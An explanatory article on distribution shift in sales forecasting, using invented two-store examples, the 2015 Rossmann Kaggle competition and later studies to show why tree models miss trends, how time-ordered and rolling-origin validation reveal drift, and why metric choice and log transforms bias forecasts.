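# Distribution Shift in Sales Forecasting: Why Models Fitted on Earlier Sales Fail on Later Ones

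## How sales change over time and how time-ordered splits reveal it

Sales forecasting estimates future sales from records of past ones. Shops use the estimates to order stock and plan staffing, and many rely on statistical models fitted to one period to forecast a later one. Such a model works only if the later period resembles the earlier one closely enough. Often it does not, because customers move away, a competitor opens, prices rise, or a product goes out of fashion. The general term for this mismatch is distribution shift, which means that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between the data used to fit the model and the data it is applied to.

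Sales forecasting usually starts from a table with one row for each store, product and day. The outcome, written y, is the number of units sold. The inputs, written X, include the weekday and month, public holidays, the price, any promotion, and past sales, such as the previous day's figure or the figure for the same weekday last week (forecasters call these lags). Forecasters can train one global model on the rows of all stores and products together, or local models that each use the rows of one store, product or product group.

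Analysts usually divide such a table by date, in a time-ordered split. The model learns from the earliest rows, called the training period. The analyst then compares models and settings on the next rows, the validation period. The last rows, the test period, are used only for a final measurement of the chosen model, because the model that scores best on the validation data tends to look slightly better there than it is. The forecast origin is the last date with known sales, and the horizon is the period after it that the model forecasts.

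Some ordinary models fail on later sales even when the rule behind the sales never changes, as two invented stores show. Store A sells 100 + 10t units in month t, and store B sells 230 − 10t, with no noise or seasonality. Over the training period, months 1 to 12, A's sales rise from 110 to 220 while B's fall from 220 to 110. In the validation period, months 13 to 15, A sells 230, 240 and 250 units, and B sells 100, 90 and 80.

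### What can change between two periods

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, describe the data at time t by a joint distribution, the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome, and split it into two factors:

$$P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) \times P_t(y \mid X)$$

Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, while the distribution of sales given those inputs stays the same. A shop that runs promotions on three days in ten instead of one in ten has covariate shift, so long as each promotion still lifts sales by as much as before. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from socio-economic factors while the make-up of its customer base changes. Concept drift is a change in the distribution of sales given the inputs. For example, the same promotion at the same price now sells less, perhaps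 because a rival has opened across the road.

The distribution of sales, $P_t(y)$, can change because the inputs change or because the relationship between inputs and sales changes, so a rise in average sales does not show which of these changed. Prior probability shift is a change in $P_t(y)$ while the distribution of inputs at any given level of sales stays the same. This rarely fits retail, where price and promotion drive sales and not the other way round.

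The term "concept drift" has no settled meaning. Lu and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) reports that others call a change in $P_t(y \mid X)$ real drift and a change in $P_t(X)$ virtual drift. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and sales, is more useful here because real and virtual drift need different repairs.

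Whether the two stores show concept drift or covariate shift depends on the columns in the table. If the only input is the store's name, the inputs do not change between the periods, but average sales for "store A" rise from 165 to 240, which is concept drift. If the month number is also an input, the relation does not change, since 100 + 10t holds in both month 1 and month 15. The inputs change instead, to month numbers that no training row contains, so the same sales figures are a case of covariate shift. Lu and colleagues note that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly, and here the passage of time is such a variable until somebody adds it to the table.

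A related idea concerns a single series of sales and not a table of inputs. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a textbook chapter, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on the time of observation. The formal version in Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, is strong stationarity: for any window length n and any shift τ,

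$$F(y_{t+\tau}, \dots, y_{t+n+\tau}) = F(y_t, \dots, y_{t+n})$$

where F is the cumulative joint distribution of the values in the window. Slide the window along the series and the distribution stays the same. A trend, meaning a sustained rise or fall in level, breaks the condition. So do seasonal swings, a changing variance and structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in the level of sales or in how sales respond to their causes.

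Non-stationary sales can still be forecast. December sales differ from January sales every year, and a model can handle this if its inputs include the month of the year and its training data covers several Decembers. Trends are harder because they move sales to levels outside the range of the training data.

### Why a decision tree cannot follow a trend

A decision tree makes forecasts by sorting rows into groups. The fitting algorithm starts with all the training rows and searches for the yes-or-no question about one input ("is the month later than 6?") that best separates high sales from low. It divides the rows by their answers and repeats the search within each part. Each final group, or leaf, stores the average sales of its training rows, which becomes the forecast for any future row that lands there.

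Suppose such a tree takes the store and the month number as inputs and grows until every leaf holds a single row. No split has a month threshold above 12, so months 13, 14 and 15 fall into the same leaves as month 12. The tree therefore forecasts 220 for A and 110 for B in all three months. Its forecasts for A are too low by 10, 20 and 30, and those for B are too high by the same amounts.

Two common summaries of these errors are forecast bias and root mean squared error (RMSE). Forecast bias is the average of forecast minus actual sales, so a positive value means that forecasts were too high on average. It is −20 for store A and +20 for store B. (Hewamalage and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, which is √((100 + 400 + 900)/3) ≈ 21.6 for each store.

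Gradient-boosted trees, which the XGBoost and LightGBM packages implement, have the same limitation. They add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and because every tree is flat beyond month 12, their sum is too. Replacing the month number with lagged sales does not help. The highest previous-month figure in A's training rows is 210, so the 220 that precedes month 13 falls in the top leaf, as does every higher value after it. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) attributes the weakness to these constant leaves. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) raises the same problem for the Walmart sales in the M5 forecasting competition, where total daily sales climb visibly over 1,941 days.

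Without the month and the store as inputs, the tree has nothing to split on, so it has one leaf and forecasts the overall training average of 165 for everything. That is too low by 75 on average for store A and too high by 75 for store B. These errors cancel when the stores are pooled, because their combined average is 165 in both the training and validation periods, so the pooled bias is zero. A manager who checked only the pooled figures would conclude that sales had not changed.

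Both the breakdown by store and the shape of the pooled distribution reveal the failure immediately. The training sales are spread evenly between 110 and 220, while the validation sales fall into two clusters, 80 to 100 and 230 to 250, with none in between. The rise in pooled RMSE from 34.5 to 75.4 signals a problem but doesn't help identify it. Adding the store's name as an input would not fix this tree, because each store's own training average is also 165. Real chains, such as the German drugstore chain Rossmann, also have stores whose sales trends differ.

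### Random and time-ordered splits

Suppose the analyst had ignored the dates and held out two of the first twelve months at random, say months 3 and 10. The tree that uses the month number would group month 3 with month 2 or month 4 and miss by 10 units, and it would miss month 10 by the same amount. The measured RMSE would be 10, less than half its RMSE of 21.6 on months 13 to 15. A random split tests whether a model can fill gaps between known months, but forecasting requires predicting months after the last known one.

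A model that scores well on a random split can do poorly on a time-ordered one. *Validation beyond the random split*, from the course book for Stanford's MS&E 125, tests three linear models on US monthly retail sales from before 2020. All three reach an R² (the share of the variation in sales that a model accounts for) above 0.9 on randomly chosen months. When the models are trained on the years up to 2012 and tested on later ones, R² drops to 0.446 for a straight-line trend and 0.378 for a model based on recent months' sales. Both are less accurate than repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier. The third model, which includes that year-ago figure, stays at 0.936.

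Part of the drop may come from the metric. R² measures errors relative to the spread of actual sales, and a growing series varies less over seven years than over twenty-seven, so the same errors give a lower R². The model also did worse than the year-ago forecast, which is stronger evidence because both were tested on the same months. Not every series shows a drop. For daily air quality in Los Angeles, Stanford MS&E 125's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* reports an R² of 0.664 with a random split and 0.686 with a time-ordered one.

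Random splits have a limited but legitimate use in forecasting. They let every row be used for both training and evaluation, which matters when the history is short. Hewamalage and colleagues accept them for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series, provided that the series is stationary and the errors are not correlated from one period to the next. For non-stationary series, they generally prefer a test that preserves time order.

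### Moving the cut-off date

A single time-ordered split tests a model from only one cut-off date. If the validation period is the weeks before Christmas, the errors mostly reflect Christmas trading. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from several cut-off dates, called origins. In the procedure described in *The cost of ensembling* (2025), the analyst divides the series in order, moves the origin forward by a fixed step after each round of forecasts, and averages the accuracy over all rounds. According to *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), this reduces the risk that one unrepresentative origin determines the result when seasons, levels or trends vary.

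The method also shows how a failure develops on the two stores. When the single-leaf tree forecasts the next three months from origins at months 6, 9 and 12, its forecast is 165 every time, and its bias for store A is −15, then −45, then −75. The tree that has the store and the month number has a bias of −20 for A at every origin, because each refit brings it level with the latest month and the trend then moves sales away from its forecast again. A steadily worsening error and a constant lag need different repairs, and averaging over all origins would obscure the difference. The Stanford course book applied its seasonal model year by year from 2005 to 2025 and found low errors in the calm years, a jump in 2008–2009 and a much larger one in 2020–2021.

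The analyst also has to decide how much old data to keep. An expanding window keeps all of it, while a fixed-length window drops the oldest rows as new ones arrive, which helps when the market has changed since those rows were recorded. For a model that forecasts each store's own average, using all twelve months at origin 12 gives store A a forecast of 165 and a bias of −75, while using only the last six months gives 195 and −45. The shorter window reduces the bias here but doesn't remove it. If sales were noisy, it would also have fewer rows to average the noise over. *The cost of ensembling* reports that most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series.

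At each new forecast origin, the analyst can refit the model or keep its parameters and only supply the newest sales as inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that users of machine-learning models mostly keep the parameters and refit only occasionally. A rolling test should follow the routine the shop will use, because otherwise it measures the performance of a different system.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, points out that time-ordered tests do not make the best use of the data and may be impossible when data are scarce. Rows also pass from the test set into the training set as the forecast origin moves, so information from the future can leak into training unnoticed. Hewamalage and colleagues warn in particular against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it, because the average of the full series includes the sales the model is supposed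 to forecast.

If sales change gradually, the last months of the history may already reflect the change, and a validation set drawn from those months will then show the loss of accuracy. But no split of the existing data can show a sudden break that happens after the last known date. Hewamalage and colleagues say that even a rolling test would then "grossly underestimate" future error.

### Telling overfitting from drift

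A high error on the validation period does not prove that anything has changed. The model may have overfitted, meaning that it memorised chance details of its training rows and would do badly on any new rows, including rows from the same months. To distinguish overfitting from a change in the data, *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) recommends keeping some rows from the training distribution out of training, then comparing the model's errors on the training rows, the held-out rows, and the data that matter.

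Ng's examples come from a classifier of cat pictures. Errors of 1%, 5% and 5% indicate overfitting, because the damage appears as soon as the rows are new. Errors of 1%, 1.5% and 10% indicate a mismatch between the two sources of data. With 10%, 11% and 20% the model is both too weak for its own training data and mismatched to the new data. In sales forecasting the set-aside rows come from the training months and the third error comes from the later period. With months 3 and 10 set aside, the two trees give these values of RMSE:

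| Inputs of the tree | Training rows | Months 3 and 10, held out | Months 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store and month number | 0 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| None | 34.4 | 35.0 | 75.4 |

The single-leaf tree is the clearer case. Its error is high on its training rows, about the same on unseen rows from the same year, and more than twice as high on later rows. More data from the first year would not help it. The other tree's error rises from 0 on its training rows to 10 on unseen rows from the same year, which is normal for a tree with one row per leaf. It then rises to 21.6 on rows from after the training period.

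Sales on neighbouring days resemble each other, so the held-out error for a Tuesday is too low when the Monday and Wednesday around it are in the training set. Some overfitting is then mistaken for drift. Holding out whole blocks of time reduces the problem. When months 6 to 8 are held out together, the first tree's held-out error rises from 10 to 14.1, which leaves a smaller gap to attribute to drift.

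The last number is ambiguous, since a later period may be harder to forecast even without drift, as December is compared with October in most shops. In *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of photographs, medical records and texts, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) also trained a model on examples from both the earlier and the later years, and attributed the loss to shift rather than difficulty. On school yearbook portraits, accuracy was 98.0% on held-out pictures from the training decades and 79.5% on pictures from later ones. Those figures do not indicate how common drift is, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell. For sales, two easy first checks are comparing with the same season a year earlier and scoring a simple benchmark forecast on the same weeks.

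### Forecasting the change, and what that risks

The usual remedy for a trend is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. Store A's series becomes +10 every month and store B's becomes −10. Both are constant and therefore stationary, so a tree with the store as an input can learn them. Adding the forecast changes to the last known sales gives 230, 240 and 250 for A and 100, 90 and 80 for B, with no error. This is a case of what OTexts calls a random walk with drift, where each value equals the last one plus an average change $c$ plus noise, and the forecast $h$ months ahead is $y_T + hc$.

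The store's name is now essential, because without it the tree averages +10 and −10, forecasts a change of zero, and returns to 220 and 110. Differencing lets the tree predict a change within its reach instead of a level beyond it, but the model still needs some input that separates stores with rising sales from those with falling sales.

Seasonal differencing subtracts the value of the same month a year earlier, and taking logarithms first steadies a series whose swings grow with its level. OTexts advises using as few differences as will make the series stationary, because extra ones create patterns that are not in the data. Differencing does not guarantee a useful model. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on a rising random walk until it is differenced. The models then do about as well as repeating the last known value, because such a series has no further pattern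 to learn.

The greater danger is that the trend stops. Suppose store A reaches 220 in month 12 and stays there. The extrapolated forecasts of 230, 240 and 250 are now too high by 10, 20 and 30, while the flat forecast of 220, which did poorly when the trend continued, is exact. Whichever method is wrong has an RMSE of 21.6. The data from months 1 to 12 favour extrapolation only if we assume that a trend which has lasted a year will last another quarter.

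Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, considered evidence that damping or ignoring trends that are unlikely to persist improves forecasts. Gardner later recalled that the practical worry behind the work was over-forecasting demand for repair and maintenance parts, which usually leads to excess stock. Their damped method shrinks each successive step of the trend by a constant factor. With a factor of one half, chosen here to make the effect visible, store A's forecasts are 225, 227.5 and 228.75. The RMSE is 14.5 if the trend continues and 7.3 if it stops. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected squared error is about 132, compared with 233 for either the flat forecast or full extrapolation.

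In practice, the odds that a sales trend will continue are rarely even, and they differ between a new shop that is still gaining customers and an old one in a shrinking town. Rolling-origin evaluation can estimate these odds by counting how often earlier trends continued past the cut-off, provided the history includes some trends that ended.

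## The Rossmann drugstore competition, 2015

Rossmann, a drugstore chain with more than 3,000 shops in seven European countries, held a public forecasting competition in late 2015. Its store managers had been predicting daily sales up to six weeks ahead, using their own methods and with uneven accuracy. The company published sales records from its German shops on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, and 3,303 teams entered. The benchmark collection *fev-bench* (2025) includes these records, *JudgeCast* (2026) tests forecasting models on them, and other experiments have used them to study stores whose trends differ.

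The contestants received daily sales for 1,115 stores from 1 January 2013 to 31 July 2015, about a million rows, together with promotions, holidays, closures and a description of each store. They had to forecast sales for the 48 days from 1 August to 17 September 2015, slightly more than the advertised six weeks. The test file had 41,088 rows, enough for 856 stores, so almost a quarter of the stores appeared only in the training data. The file also listed the promotions, holidays and closures for those days, so contestants did not have to predict them.

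Kaggle divided the test period by date into two parts. During the contest, it scored every submission on one part and showed the results on a public leaderboard. It kept the scores on the other part hidden until the end, then used them for the final ranking, the private leaderboard. Teams could submit many times and adjust their models to the public scores, so the public dates served as a second validation period and only the private dates provided an independent test.

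The score was the root mean squared percentage error (RMSPE):

$$\text{RMSPE} = \sqrt{\text{average of } \left(1 - \frac{\hat{y}_i}{y_i}\right)^2 \text{ over all stores and days}}$$

Here $y_i$ is a store's actual sales on one day, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast, and the average skips days without sales. A score of 0.10 means errors of roughly 10%. The measure penalizes forecasts that are too high much more than those that are too low. Forecasting 1,000 when the store sells 10 gives an error of 9,900% for that day, while forecasting 10 when it sells 1,000 gives an error of 99%. One overlooked holiday can therefore ruin the score of an otherwise good model.

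### Trends and breaks in the stores

The contestant who finished 66th looked for patterns shared across the Rossmann stores before fitting any model, and found that most stores had no clear sales trend over the two and a half years. The yearly pattern was mostly due to Christmas, and a two-week cycle came from promotions that ran every other week. But some stores grew steadily and others shrank, so the situation of stores A and B did occur in a minority of stores.

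In *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) reviewed six such contests and reached a similar view by measuring how strong the trend was in every series. Rossmann's trends were weaker than those of most series in M4, a later academic forecasting competition. Part of the difference probably arises because most M4 series were monthly, quarterly or yearly, and daily sales like Rossmann's are noisier. A shop can lose several per cent of its sales a year and still score low on this measure.

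A few stores had structural breaks. One published script, which placed 13th, deletes the early history of 27 stores because sales in that period looked so different from the rest. The 66th-placed contestant did much the same for stores with large validation errors, choosing the cut-off dates by looking at graphs. Several other stores had no data for the second half of 2014. Validation periods close to that gap produced large errors for those stores, which could be mistaken for drift on a chart of errors over time.

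### Jacobusse's winning method

Gert Jacobusse won with XGBoost, a package for gradient-boosted trees. According to his *Winning Model Documentation* (2015), he used the last six weeks of the history as a validation set and spent nearly all his effort on the inputs.

The largest group of inputs summarised each store's recent sales. For every row, Jacobusse used the store's sales up to the end of the previous month to calculate averages over the last quarter, half-year, year and two years, separately for weekdays, promotion days and holidays. He did this the same way for training and test rows, so no row's averages included sales from its own month. Another group of inputs counted the days before, into and after events such as promotions, the summer holidays, a refurbishment or the opening of a competitor.

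The third group dealt with trends. For each store, Jacobusse fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to the last quarter and again to the last year. Its inputs were the day number, the day of the week and promotions. The regression could extrapolate because a straight line in the day number continues past the last known date. Jacobusse then gave the result to the trees as an input. Bojer and Meldgaard count this adjustment among the main reasons for the win.

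The trees still cannot forecast sales above the highest value in their training rows, but training one model on all the stores helps. If the regression puts store A at 230, a level A never reached in training, the trees can group that row with rows from larger stores where the regression also gave 230 and sales were in fact near 230. Only the very largest stores would exceed the range of sales in the training rows. The regression's forecast would not help a model trained on store A alone, because none of its training rows would have sales above 220.

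Jacobusse had more inputs than the model could use without overfitting, so he trained over 500 models on random selections of inputs and calculated the validation error of every pair of them, around 125,000 pairs. Picking the best of so many pairs on one six-week period ought to favour those that were merely lucky in those weeks. Jacobusse was surprised to find no sign of this, and the final ensemble led on both leaderboards. The randomly generated models differed only in their inputs, so their errors were probably similar, which would make luck matter less than the number of pairs suggests.

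Much of the accuracy came from inputs unrelated to drift. In *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) report that the winner beat a simple benchmark, the median for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status, by 31%. By their calculations, the winner's error was 26% as large as that of the seasonal naive method, which repeats the last season's values, and the 50th-placed team's was 29% as large. They think known promotions and holidays explain most of this advantage.

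### What the month-ahead models reveal about drift

August sales were unknown, so for the September forecasts Jacobusse trained "month ahead" models, which left the most recent month out of every summary and trend. On the validation set, these models were almost as good as those that used all the latest data. Jacobusse concluded that recent changes matter little for sales six weeks ahead and that the Rossmann figures come from "a fairly stationary process".

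The result is good evidence against sudden, widespread changes. If sales across the chain had shifted in the last month before the forecast, the models that ignored that month would have been less accurate than those that used it. The result is weaker evidence against steady trends. A line fitted to months 1 to 11 of store A gives exactly 230 for month 13, the same as a line fitted to months 1 to 12, so a model with an extrapolated trend among its inputs loses almost no accuracy by skipping a month, even when the trend is strong. Averages over a quarter or a year also change slowly whatever happens in the latest month. The comparison covers all stores together, so it could not reveal a few dozen where the latest month made a large difference. "Fairly stationary" is best read as describing the typical store after accounting for promotions, weekdays and holidays.

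### Errors that differ from one period to the next

Even with stable stores, the measured error depended heavily on the weeks chosen. The 66th-placed contestant used rolling-origin evaluation with six-week test periods and found that the RMSPE of one model on one range of stores varied from 0.103 to 0.125, an increase of about a fifth. Most stores had no trend that would explain this, but some weeks contain more days that are hard to forecast. The contestant therefore expected the ranking to shift a lot between the public and private leaderboards, and it did.

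In *Rossmann Store Sales* (2015), the 14th-placed contestant reports that the final model scored just under 0.10 on the public dates, ranking 66th, and 0.10999 on the private dates. Its error grew by about a tenth, but it climbed 52 places because the error of most teams above it grew more. When nearly everyone's error rises at once, harder weeks are a likelier cause than a fault in one model, though the teams whose error grew most had probably also tuned too closely to the public scores. Jacobusse noticed a similar difference in the other direction. A script that many teams shared did much better on the public leaderboard than Jacobusse could reproduce on the last six weeks of the history.

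The private scores of the 66th-placed contestant also allow a comparison between local and global models. Separate linear models for each store scored 0.11974, which alone would have placed 516th. One XGBoost model shared by all stores scored 0.11839, which would have placed 379th. The XGBoost model did slightly better even though its trees could not follow a trend, while the linear models could because their inputs included the number of days since the start. So few stores had a trend that the inability to extrapolate did little harm on average. However, the two approaches differed in both the type of model and the sharing of data, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

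The average of the two forecasts scored 0.11262. The three scores imply that the two models' percentage errors had a correlation of about 0.79. The models were wrong on mostly the same days, but their errors differed enough for averaging to cut the error by 5%. The contestant remarked that a business might prefer to accept the extra 0.007 in error and keep the simpler, readable model.

A random split of the same data gives a lower error estimate. The 13th-place script held out a random tenth of its rows and had an RMSPE of 0.090 on them, although its private score must have been close to 0.11, given the 14th-place score. Drift doesn't explain the whole gap, because the script had smoothed unusual days before measuring the error and had used the held-out rows to calculate each store's average sales.

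Guo and Berkhahn, whose team finished third, made a cleaner comparison in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (2016). They tested the same methods on a random tenth of the data and on the latest tenth, using the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the percentage errors. The error of boosted trees rose from 0.122 on the random rows to 0.152 on the latest ones, and that of a neural network rose from 0.070 to 0.101. Two weaker methods did slightly better on the latest rows. A random forest, which averages many independent trees, went from 0.167 to 0.158, and a method that copies the most similar past rows went from 0.315 to 0.290. The later weeks were therefore probably no harder to predict in themselves. The models' inputs were the store, its state, the date and the promotion, but not recent sales, so they could learn a store's current sales level from neighbouring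 days only when the test rows were chosen at random.

### Why the best forecasts were multiplied by 0.985

Several contestants finished by multiplying all their forecasts by a constant slightly below 1. Jacobusse used 0.995, which was the best value on both the validation set and the public test. Someone on the Kaggle forum had derived 0.985 mathematically, and Jacobusse wrote afterwards that this value would have brought the private score "well below 0.10". The 14th-placed contestant chose 0.98 because it fitted the public leaderboard best. Contestants in the M5 competition later did the same kind of tuning.

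The metric, RMSPE, is enough to explain why every forecast needed lowering, even if sales had not fallen since the training period. If a shop is equally likely to sell 80 or 125 units, a forecast of 100 is 25% too high in the first case and 20% too low in the second. Lowering the forecast reduces the larger error, and RMSPE is lowest at a forecast of about 93, although average sales are 102.5.

The general result follows from the way most teams trained their models, which was on the logarithm of sales. Suppose that log sales, given everything the model knows, are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s². A model that minimises squared error in log units then forecasts μ. Exponentiating gives $m = e^{\mu}$, the median of sales. For any forecast f, the expected squared percentage error is

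$$E\left[\left(\frac{y - f}{y}\right)^2\right] = 1 - 2f\,E\left[\frac{1}{y}\right] + f^2\,E\left[\frac{1}{y^2}\right]$$

The derivative with respect to f is zero at $f = E[1/y] \,/\, E[1/y^2]$. With normal log sales, $E[1/y] = e^{-\mu + s^2/2}$ and $E[1/y^2] = e^{-2\mu + 2s^2}$, so the best forecast is

$$f^* = e^{\mu - 1.5s^2} = m \times e^{-1.5s^2}$$

A factor of 0.985 corresponds to an s of about 0.10. For this s, the best forecast has an RMSPE of $\sqrt{1 - e^{-s^2}}$, or about 0.10, which is close to the scores at the top of the leaderboard. So a team could have calculated the factor from the size of its own errors, without assuming anything about how sales would change in August.

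The gain is small: with s at 0.10, the RMSPE is 0.1009 without a correction, 0.1002 with a factor of 0.995 and 0.0998 with 0.985. This explains why the 66th-placed contestant could not confirm the benefit of 0.985 in rolling tests, where the differences between periods were larger than the effect, although it helped on both leaderboards. It also explains how Jacobusse's validation set could favour 0.995. If sales in those six weeks happened to run 1% above the model's forecasts across the chain, the best factor would rise from 0.985 to 0.995, so a single period is too short to measure a correction of this size.

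But Jacobusse's "well below 0.10" suggests a larger gain than 0.0004. The rest could come from occasional very bad days, which the normal distribution understates. It could also come from forecasts that were a little too high in the private weeks, in which case some of the benefit of 0.985 did come from a change in sales.

### The opposite correction for average sales

A shop that orders stock usually wants to know average sales, and the median is too low for that. If log sales are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and median sales are m, then mean sales are $m \times e^{s^2/2}$. The mean is 0.5% above the median for s = 0.10 and 13% above it for s = 0.5, while the factor that minimises RMSPE falls to 0.69 for s = 0.5.

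*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) studies this problem in models that forecast sales of Amazon's own devices up to 24 weeks ahead. Boosted trees, neural networks and linear regressions trained on log sales all forecast too low, in every region and for every type of device examined. The cause is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. To test this explanation, More checked the forecasts on the training rows. The errors averaged close to zero in log units, but the same forecasts were clearly too low after exponentiating. Drift could not be responsible, because the models had been fitted on those same rows.

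The simplest correction in More's study multiplies every forecast by the average of the exponentiated log errors, which removed up to half of the bias. Using a separate factor for each range of forecast sales worked better because high-selling items needed a larger correction. For boosted trees in one region, the factors ranged from 1.015 for the smallest forecasts to 1.687 for the largest. In the best reported case, separate factors lowered the MAPE at 12 weeks from 39% to 25%. More points out that the method assumes the factors will still hold on new data. If sales become noisier, the factors will be too small, even if median sales stay the same.

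A constant bias on validation data is therefore not by itself evidence of drift. With s at 0.10, forecasts tuned for RMSPE are about 2% below average sales in every period, even if the shops are stable. An analyst can check whether sales have moved by calculating the bias in log units before applying any factor. This removes the effect of the transformation, while a general 2% fall in sales still leaves the forecasts about 0.02 too high. Comparing the later period with held-out rows from the training months also helps, since a bias caused by the metric or the logarithm appears in both.

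## Stores with different trends: experiments on the Rossmann data

Bohdan Pavlyshenko used the Rossmann data in two studies of models that lose accuracy after the training period. The 2019 study uses the published sales, while the 2022 study adds artificial trends that differ between stores, recreating the situation of stores A and B on a larger scale.

### How much of the gap is overfitting

Pavlyshenko (2019), in *Machine-Learning Models for Sales Time Series Forecasting*, trained a random forest on promotions, the weekday, the day of the month and the month. None of these inputs identifies a store, so the forest presumably covered only one. Its mean absolute error was 3.9% of average sales in the training period and 11.6% in the later validation period.

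Drift could explain part of the increase. The forest had no input for the year, so any growth from one July to the next would have made its forecasts too low. But a random forest also has a much lower error on its training rows than on new ones, even without drift.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Each tree trains on a random sample of days drawn with replacement, which omits about 36.8% of them. No two days in the Rossmann history share the same month, day of the month and weekday, so a fully grown tree has a separate leaf for every day in its sample and predicts that day's sales exactly. About 63.2% of the trees therefore have no error on any given training day, and the average over all trees has about 36.8% of the error it would have on an unseen day. If Pavlyshenko let the trees grow fully, which is the software's default, the training error of 3.9% corresponds to an error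 of about 10.6% (3.9% / 0.368) on unseen days from the training period.

That leaves only one percentage point of the 7.7-point gap for drift and any difference in difficulty between the periods. The out-of-bag error, which is calculated for each training day using only the trees that were not trained on that day, would have measured this directly.

### Correcting the bias with a regression

Pavlyshenko notes that forecasts for the later period are often too high or too low by a stable amount when sales are non-stationary. The proposed repair is a linear regression of actual sales on predicted sales, fitted on the validation set:

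$$y_t = a + b\,\hat{y}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's forecast, $\varepsilon_t$ is the remaining error, and $a + b\,\hat{y}_t$ is the corrected forecast. Least squares with a constant term always makes the average error zero on the rows used for fitting, even if the original bias was due to chance. A better score on the validation set is therefore no evidence that the correction works. Testing the correction requires a third period, later than the validation set, and the study reports no such test.

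Store A shows how the correction could fail. The tree that uses the month number forecasts 220 for months 13 to 15, when average sales are 240, so the regression adds 20. If the shop keeps the same tree, the corrected forecast for months 16 to 18 is 240, but average sales are 270. The bias is −30, compared with −50 without the correction and zero on the validation set. If the shop refits the tree on all 15 months, the forecast rises to 250, adding 20 gives 270, and the bias is zero. But if A's growth stops at month 15, the refitted tree's forecasts are already right, and the correction makes them 20 too high.

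The repair thus works when the same bias recurs after every refit. Across a chain, it would also need separate coefficients for each store or group of similar stores, because a single constant can't both raise the forecasts for A and lower those for B.

The study does have a third period in its experiment on stacking, a method that feeds the forecasts of several models into another model. The final model was a Lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero, and Pavlyshenko fitted it on the validation set. The errors, again as a share of average sales, were as follows:

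| Model | Validation period | Last period | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 14.6% | 13.9% | 0.7 |
| Random forest | 13.6% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| Lasso | 13.4% | 11.5% | 1.9 |
| Neural network | 13.6% | 11.3% | 2.3 |
| ARIMA | 13.8% | 11.4% | 2.4 |
| Stacking | 12.6% | 10.2% | 2.4 |

Every model did better on the last period, even though it was further from the training data. Those weeks were probably easier to forecast, so the change in error alone would not have revealed any drift they contained. The two tree-based models (the random forest and extra trees, a variant with more random splits) improved least. This would fit a mild trend that the trees could not follow, but two periods are too few to establish one.

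Stacking also provides indirect evidence about the bias correction, since it regresses actual sales on several forecasts instead of one. It beat the best single model by 0.8 points on the validation set and 1.1 points on the last period, so the fitted coefficients still worked in the last period. Some or all of that gain may come from averaging models with different errors, which helps even when none of them is biased.

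### Comparing sales densities store by store

For the second study, *Forecasting of Non-Stationary Sales Time Series Using Deep Learning* (Pavlyshenko, 2022) added arbitrary trends to the Rossmann sales, store by store, and then split the data by date. It then plotted the probability density of sales (a smoothed histogram) for the training and validation periods, first for all stores together and then for individual stores. For some stores the two densities differed because the added trend had moved sales to a new level by the validation period.

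Breaking sales down by store matters more in a large chain than in the two-store example, where the pooled sales split into two obvious clusters. In a chain with stores of every size, a store whose sales grow from 5,000 to 6,000 a day moves into a range that other stores already occupy, and a shrinking store may take its old place. The pooled density can then stay almost the same even though many stores' sales have changed.

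Plotting densities requires no forecasting model, so overfitting cannot cause a difference between the training and validation curves. However, a density ignores the order of the days, and a validation period in June and July lacks the training period's Christmas peak, so the two curves will differ even in a stable store. Comparing the validation period with the same months a year earlier avoids most of this problem. The plots also cannot show whether a difference comes from covariate shift or concept drift.

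### A neural network with a trend block

Pavlyshenko then built a neural network that learns a trend for each store while it learns everything else. The network begins with embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that stand for categories such as the store or the month, and which training adjusts along with the other parameters. An input block combines the embeddings with the remaining inputs into 256 values. These go to two separate groups of layers. The main block calculates an ordinary sales forecast f(x), and the trend block calculates a single number w(x), the trend weight. The final forecast is

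$$\hat{y} = f(x) + w(x)\,t$$

where t is normalised time, meaning the date minus the average date and divided by the standard deviation. Both blocks train together to minimise the error of the sum. Because x includes the store, each store can have its own weight.

For stores A and B, the average training month is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 3.45 months. The exact solution is f = 165 for both stores, with a weight of 34.5 for A and −34.5 for B. Month 13 has a normalised time of 1.88, which gives the correct forecasts of 165 + 65 = 230 for A and 165 − 65 = 100 for B. The trend term keeps growing after the last training date, so the network can extrapolate.

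With the trend block, the RMSE on the validation period fell from 1,076 to 943 over all stores, a 12% reduction that Pavlyshenko calls small. The effect varied widely among the three stores shown separately, where the RMSE fell from 706 to 646, from 3,699 to 1,753, and from 2,515 to 572. The store embedding has 151 entries, so the experiment seems to have used about 150 of Rossmann's 1,115 stores. If each store had equal weight in the overall figure, the last two of these stores would account for about 40% of the total reduction in squared error.

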